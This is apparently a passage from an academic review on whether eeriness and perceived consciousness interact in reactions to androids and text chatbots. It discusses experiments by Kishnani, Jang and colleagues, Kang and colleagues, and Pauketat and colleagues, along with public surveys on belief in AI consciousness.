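Suppose the calming task lowers eeriness by 0.5 points and raises perceived consciousness by 5 points out of 100. Then 5 / −0.5 = −10, so each extra point of eeriness would lower perceived consciousness by about 10 points. This estimate is valid only if the calming task affects the judgement solely by reducing unease about the android. The comparison with the funny film can make that assumption more believable but can't prove it.

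### What each view predicts

| View | Prediction for the calmed group, compared with the neutral group |
|---|---|
| Seeing feeling in a machine causes the unease | No change in perceived consciousness |
| People feel unease when they stop seeing a mind | No change, unless the unease also makes them see even less of a mind; then a rise |
| The machine's looks cause the unease | No change, because everyone sees the same android |
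| Feelings toward a machine shape how much mind people see | A rise |

Two of the views allow perceived consciousness to rise when people are calmed. Repeating the experiment with an unsettling machine that nobody would take for a person, such as a large robotic spider, would help to tell these two views apart. If calmed people are just returning to an earlier impression that the machine had a mind, calming them should make little difference to how conscious they think the spider is. If discomfort lowers perceived consciousness in general, calming them should make the spider seem more conscious too.

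Unchanged judgements of consciousness would count against the fourth view only if the calming task had clearly reduced eeriness and the study was large enough to detect an effect that matters. For example, the researchers could decide in advance that a difference of less than two points out of 100 is too small to matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes differences of two points or more.

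Perceived consciousness might also fall. None of the four views predicts this, but we would expect it if unease makes people suspect that a machine is conscious, as the reversed analysis of Yam and colleagues' data would imply.

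## Whether the findings apply to chatbots without a body

Many people now encounter AI as text on a screen or a voice from a phone, not as a robot. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI TOPLINE* (2026), a February survey, 29% of US adults named chatbots as the first kind of AI that came to mind, and 8% named robots or science fiction. Pew also reports that about a quarter use chatbots daily and one in ten use them for emotional support.

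If unease comes only from a machine's looks, chatbots should rarely cause it, because they have no eyes or skin. But if people are uneasy because a machine seems to feel, a chatbot could disturb them as much as the supercomputer that Gray and Wegner described as feeling hunger and fear. MacDorman's comparison of machines that people saw with machines they only read about also suggests that supposed feelings matter more when there is nothing to look at. Unlike those readers, though, chatbot users have a conversation to go on, and a polite exchange about train times leaves less room for alarming ideas than a description of a computer that feels hunger.

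### Whether text alone can be eerie

Comșa, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests that people may connect more easily with AI through text because it avoids the uncanny valley. The suggestion is tentative, made in passing, and based on one study from 2019. According to *From robots to chatbots*, a review of research on human-AI interaction, eeriness doesn't have to come from something people see. In studies it describes, chatbots that posed as a real person could seem eerie even when they were empathetic and sociable, but chatbots that identified themselves as language models did not. Deception may explain the eeriness better than the chatbot's apparent mind does, because someone who discovers that a sympathetic stranger was a program has reason to feel uneasy whether or not they think the program feels anything.

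Kishnani (2025), in an MIT master's thesis titled *The Uncanny Valley*, like Mori's essay, tried to produce the uncanny valley effect in text. Sixty people, mainly MIT graduate students, each chatted for five minutes with one of three partners. One was OpenAI's GPT-4o, told to "converse like you are human but not quite" and to be in the uncanny valley. Another was GPT-4o, told to talk like a human who can eat, see and smell. The third was the researcher. Both chatbots had to hide that they were AI, and a delay slowed their replies to the researcher's typing speed of 43 words a minute. Participants then filled in the Godspeed questionnaire, a common set of five-point scales for rating robots.

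| Chat partner | Likeability | Animacy | Human-likeness | Intelligence | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Uncanny" chatbot | 3.37 | 2.64 | 2.20 | 3.07 | 2.80 |
| Human-like chatbot | 4.07 | 3.45 | 3.26 | 3.62 | 2.88 |
| Researcher | 4.13 | 3.58 | 3.38 | 3.94 | 2.82 |

The "uncanny" chatbot scored lowest on every scale. Its average across all five was 0.68 points below the human-like chatbot's and 0.81 below the researcher's, and both differences were statistically significant. Kishnani tested only this overall average, so the test doesn't show which individual scales differed significantly. Participants complained about "flowery" language, and one disliked the chatbot's opening line: "It's curious you're here. What strange thoughts could we possibly exchange today?"

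Kishnani's ratings don't show an uncanny valley in text, although Kishnani concludes that one exists. The partner people liked least was also the one they found least human, and none of the 20 people who chatted with it thought it was a person. We would expect the same result if people simply liked partners more the more human they seemed. Showing a dip would have required a fourth partner that talked like an obvious machine and that people liked better than the "uncanny" one.

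The experiment didn't measure eeriness either. The closest measure was the safety scale, which covers how secure and comfortable people felt, and the three partners' scores on it differed by at most 0.08 points. People may have disliked the "uncanny" chatbot simply because it was pompous. The instructions also didn't specify what makes a conversation uncanny, and GPT-4o produced a lot of talk about existence and the cosmos. A chatbot that sounds normal until it responds inappropriately to someone's grief might affect people differently.

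Participants' guesses about whether they were chatting with a person or an AI are more informative. Twelve of the 20 people who chatted with the researcher thought they were talking to an AI, and six of the 20 who chatted with the human-like chatbot thought they were talking to a person. People liked these two partners best, but they should have liked them least if doubt about whether something is human were enough to put people off.

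Ratings of animacy and likeability fell together, so the less appealing chatbot also seemed less alive. Disliking a machine may make people see less of a mind in it, but the instructions changed everything the chatbot wrote, which could have lowered both ratings directly. The standard human-likeness scale includes an item that runs from "unconscious" to "conscious". Answers to that item would be a better measure of perceived consciousness than the average for the whole scale, but Kishnani reports only the average.

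### A counselor that confides its feelings

In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) varied how human a chatbot looked and, separately, how much it talked about its own feelings. They had 193 Korean students chat with Cure, an AI counselor, about academic stress, relationships and time management. Its profile picture was either a photograph of a woman or an image of a faceless robotic device. Cure gave every student the same information, but presented it as plain fact, as a painful experience that someone else had told it about, or as a painful experience of its own. The researchers scripted both sides of the conversation, so students chose their replies from buttons.

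| Rating, out of 7 | Plain fact | Someone else's experience | Cure's own experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness, robot picture | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Closeness, woman's picture | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |
| Human-likeness, robot picture | 3.13 | 4.24 | 3.26 |
| Human-likeness, woman's picture | 2.65 | about 3.28 | 3.34 |

Students felt closer to Cure the more it confided when it had the woman's picture, but when it had the robot picture, closeness rose and then fell as it confided more. Jang and colleagues call this pattern "uncanny valley-like". They explain it much as Gray and Wegner would, by saying that people don't expect deep feelings from a machine but find the same words natural from something that looks human.

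Their evidence that confiding makes Cure seem more able to feel comes from a separate group of 41 adults, who read all three versions. Ratings of experience rose from 3.24 for the plain-fact version to 3.78 for the second and 4.34 for the third, the most confiding. But in the main experiment, when Cure had the robot picture, human-likeness fell by about a point between the second version and the third on the same Godspeed scale, which includes an item about being conscious. So the most confiding version scored higher on one measure related to consciousness and lower on another.

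The 41 adults could compare the versions side by side, which would have made the differences stand out. The students may also have thought that the robot was faking. The human-likeness scale includes an item from "fake" to "natural", and overall the students rated Cure as more human-like with the robot picture than with the woman's, which suggests that they were judging sincerity as much as resemblance. If they pulled back because they didn't believe Cure felt anything, their reason was nearly the opposite of the one Gray and Wegner propose. It would have helped to ask the students after the chat how much Cure could feel, but Jang and colleagues asked only beforehand, about AI counselors in general.

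The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure eeriness or discomfort. Feeling less close to a counselor isn't the same as finding it creepy. They did ask whether Cure's remarks seemed inappropriate, uncomfortable or awkward, and the answers did not differ significantly between versions. This is modest evidence that the students were not uneasy, although the questions were about the remarks rather than Cure itself. The peak also needs confirming because it is in the one group from which the researchers removed 21 suspicious responses, leaving 31 people.

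Every student saw a picture, so the experiment can't show how people would react to Cure in a plain text window. Jang and colleagues mention a proposal that people imagine a human-like partner when they can't see one. If they do, confiding might bring them closer to a plain chatbot, as it did with the woman's picture, but if they imagine software, confiding might put them off. Jang and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people felt some discomfort with chatbots, and more when the chatbot had a human-like avatar. Removing the avatar therefore seems to reduce the discomfort but not always eliminate it.

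### Voices, faces and words

There is less evidence about voice. *From robots to chatbots* notes that few studies compare spoken and written chatbots, because researchers have mostly tested voices that belonged to animated avatars. People in those studies responded best when the expressiveness of the speech suited the avatar's movements, so the results are weak evidence about a voice on its own. According to Jang and colleagues, other experiments have found that people are uneasy about smart speakers described as able to feel. In those experiments, the unease came from the description rather than the sound.

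A voice could be eerie for either of the reasons that apply to a face. Odd timing or pitch might bother listeners who have no opinion about the speaker's mind, since people are as practised at hearing voices as they are at reading faces. A voice might also suggest feeling. For example, an assistant that sighs before answering may seem to have an inner life that the same answer in text would not suggest. An experiment that only compared text with speech would not separate these two explanations.

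Researchers can also have a person speak a chatbot's words. In *A truly human interface*, an early experiment of this kind, most people who chatted with a program by text realized it was a chatbot, even though they expected to meet another participant. When a person spoke the program's words face to face, only a small minority realized the words came from a chatbot, though many thought the speaker was acting.

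In the University of York doctoral thesis *Ghosts in the Machine*, Syme (2025) adapted this method to study perceived consciousness. The words of modern language models could pass for a human's when paired with a natural human appearance. Syme concludes that appearance and content independently affect people's impressions of machine minds. If so, a chatbot without a face should generally seem less conscious than an android that says the same things, but what it says should still affect how conscious it seems.

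This fits reasonably well with the results for Cure. The effect of Cure's words on closeness and trust depended on the picture. For human-likeness, the rating most like perceived consciousness, this dependence was not statistically significant (p = 0.051). How close people feel to a machine may depend on whether its words suit its looks, even if words and looks each add separately to the impression of a mind.

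Syme also found that people's judgements of consciousness and intelligence differed only for machines. Someone can therefore be impressed by a chatbot's answers without thinking it is conscious. Syme's summary of the thesis mentions perceived consciousness but not eeriness.

### What makes a chatbot seem conscious

Comșa argues that nobody can currently settle whether AI systems are conscious, because there is no accepted theory of consciousness, but that researchers can find out why people think they are. Few researchers have studied the causes directly so far, but Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) did in *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*. They had 123 South Koreans rate, from 1 to 5, how conscious the AI seemed in each of 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. The participants knew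 that an AI had written the passages.

The researchers had already scored each passage on eight features: self-reflection, logical reasoning, empathy, emotion, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and expressing a point of view. They then fitted a separate equation to each participant's ratings:

rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₈x₈

Each x is a passage's score on one feature. Each b estimates how much that participant's rating changed with one more point of the feature, if the other seven stayed the same. The equation fitted significantly for 82 of the 123 participants. Among those 82, self-reflection had a clear effect for 39 and emotion for 35, and both mainly raised perceived consciousness. Knowledge, which had a clear effect for 39 participants, mainly lowered it. These results suggest that a chatbot would tend to seem more conscious when it reflects on its own motives than when it lists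 the causes of the First World War.

Empathy made little difference overall to how conscious the AI seemed. People saw more consciousness when the AI expressed feelings of its own, but not when it recognized someone else's. This suggests that companies can build a chatbot that responds kindly to a user's sadness without making it seem much more conscious.

Participants disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Kang and colleagues sorted them into seven groups, including one that responded mostly to unexpected replies and another that thought fluent writing made the AI seem less conscious. The study also used the AI's passages unedited. A passage in which the AI reflects on itself may also discuss consciousness outright, so an effect attributed to self-reflection might come from that more direct claim. Comparing versions of the same passage with and without the reflective sentence would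 be a better test.

The kind of reflection a chatbot expresses matters. Kishnani's "uncanny" chatbot talked constantly about existence, yet people rated it as less alive than the other partners. Perhaps they took its grand remarks about the cosmos as a performance, and a specific remark about its own state would have seemed more like evidence of a mind. Kang and colleagues did not ask people how comfortable the passages made them feel, so their results don't show whether the sentences that suggested consciousness also caused unease.

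Companies can also change what a chatbot says about itself. Comșa asked several chatbots whether they were conscious, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash replied in March 2026 that it was not. Such answers probably reflect how companies train their systems rather than self-knowledge. But Comșa thinks a denial phrased with "I" may confuse users, because it imitates a conscious speaker while denying that there is one. Having a chatbot deny that it is conscious could therefore make it seem less conscious but perhaps more unsettling.

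### Sentience and autonomy

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, changed beliefs about an AI directly. In four preregistered experiments, 2,702 Americans read about a fictional assistant called Corion, which does calculations and searches for information. Some read that it was autonomous and could switch itself on and choose its own goals. Others read that it was sentient and had moods and emotions. Two of the experiments used every combination of autonomy and sentience.

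Describing Corion as autonomous or as sentient made people see more of a mind in it, but sentience had the larger effect. When the researchers varied one ability at a time, autonomy raised perceived mind by about 28 points out of 100 and sentience raised it by about 45. In the experiments that combined them, sentience accounted for 61% and 49% of the variation in perceived mind that the other ability did not explain, compared with 14% and 11% for autonomy.

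The pattern was different for threat, which participants rated by how much they agreed with statements such as that AI may harm future generations. Describing Corion as autonomous increased agreement in all three experiments that tested it, by about half a point out of seven in the first and by less in the others. Describing Corion as sentient also increased agreement by about half a point when autonomy wasn't mentioned, but had no significant effect in the two larger experiments that also told people whether Corion was autonomous.

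One explanation is that people assume a sentient machine is also autonomous. When participants read nothing about Corion's autonomy, describing it as sentient raised its perceived autonomy by about 37 points out of 100. People may therefore have worried more about Corion's assumed autonomy than about its sentience. Pauketat and colleagues also suggest that news about AI after ChatGPT's release could have changed the results.

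This may not conflict with Gray and Wegner's experiment, in which the computer that could feel was eerie and the one that could plan was not, because the threat questions were about whether AI in general is dangerous, not whether Corion was creepy. Someone may find a chatbot that claims to be sad creepy but not dangerous, and may have the opposite reaction to a program that trades shares on its own. Pauketat and colleagues also changed people's beliefs about a mind and then measured their reaction, so the results don't show whether feeling threatened changes how much mind people see. Corion was not a typical chatbot either, since the sentient version could enjoy a cool breeze.

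### How many people think chatbots are conscious

In 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a survey in which 67% of respondents thought there was some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), a paper critical of such judgements, points out that frequent users were more inclined to think so.

Respondents to a larger survey in May 2024 were more cautious. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 US adults how likely it was that any AI system had subjective experience at the time. The median answer was 5%, and the average was 16% because a minority gave much higher figures. Among 582 AI researchers, the median was 1% and the average 12%. Both groups thought it more likely in the future. The public's median was 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100, and the researchers' medians were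 25% and 70%.

The surveys don't contradict each other, because even a 5% chance counts as some possibility. Attributing "some" consciousness to a machine is also a low threshold. Comșa describes a study in which most people attributed at least a degree of consciousness to GPT-3, a voice chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner. These answers predate the chatbots that people use in late 2026, so beliefs may have shifted in either direction since then.

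People who say that a chatbot is conscious may not firmly believe it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes genuine beliefs from mere verbal endorsements, which can use the same words. People may also have impressions of a mind that they don't report in surveys. Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, describe an online study of 469 people who explained the behavior of a human or one of three social AIs. People often explained what the human-like AIs did in terms of thoughts and beliefs, but this did not correlate with whether they said that the AI had a mind.

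Kang and colleagues also found that people who used chatbots more often thought Claude 3 Opus was more likely to be conscious (a correlation of 0.31), as did people who said they knew more about language models (0.34). Comfort might explain the link with frequent use, if regular users feel more at ease with chatbots and this makes them more willing to see them as conscious.

But none of these surveys asked about comfort, and people who already think a chatbot is conscious may talk to it more. Regular users have also seen more of what chatbots can do, including talking about themselves, and may have changed their minds because of what they learned. Knowing more about AI doesn't always go with believing it is conscious, since the AI researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey gave a lower median estimate than the public.

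### Discomfort and perceived mind in the same experiment

One experiment with a text chatbot measured both reactions. According to Guingrich and Graziano, in 2020 Stein and colleagues showed 134 German speakers either Cleverbot, a text-only chatbot, or a humanoid robot with a computer-generated woman's face. The researchers told participants that the AI ran on either a simple algorithm or a complex one with empathy, emotions and an understanding of the user.

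People saw more of a mind in the robot than in the chatbot, whichever description they read. When the algorithm was simple, the robot also made them more uncomfortable than the chatbot did.

If discomfort strongly reduced perceived mind, and nothing else differed, people should have seen more of a mind in the less disturbing chatbot than in the robot. But the robot also had a face, which could have suggested a mind directly and hidden any effect of discomfort. The result fits both Gray and Wegner's view that seeing a mind causes the unease and the view that the robot's looks separately caused the unease and the impression of a mind. The ratings covered mental abilities in general, so they don't isolate consciousness.

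The other studies measured at most one of the two, or used something related in its place:

| Study | Eeriness or discomfort | Perceived consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues (2020) | Discomfort | Perceived mind |
| Kishnani | No, but comfort and liking | No, but animacy and human-likeness |
| Jang and colleagues | No, but closeness and trust | Perceived experience, in a separate group |
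| Kang and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Pauketat and colleagues | No, but threat from AI in general | Perceived sentience and mind |
| Dreksler and colleagues | No | Yes, for AI systems in general |

Text makes it easier to run a well-controlled experiment, because researchers can change one sentence and leave everything else the same. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* proposes showing people the same language model through four different interfaces and asking them how likely it is to be conscious. Since the model is the same, any sharp differences in their answers must come from how people judge it. Adding questions about eeriness would show whether the interfaces that unsettle people also make the model seem more or less conscious.

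Researchers could also remove an ominous opening line, like the one in Kishnani's experiment, and keep the rest of the conversation word for word. If people then felt less uneasy and thought the chatbot more conscious, that would be better evidence for an effect of discomfort than any comparison between a chatbot and a robot. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because the opening line, "what strange thoughts could we possibly exchange", also hints that the chatbot has a mind. Calming people before they read the unedited conversation would avoid that problem.
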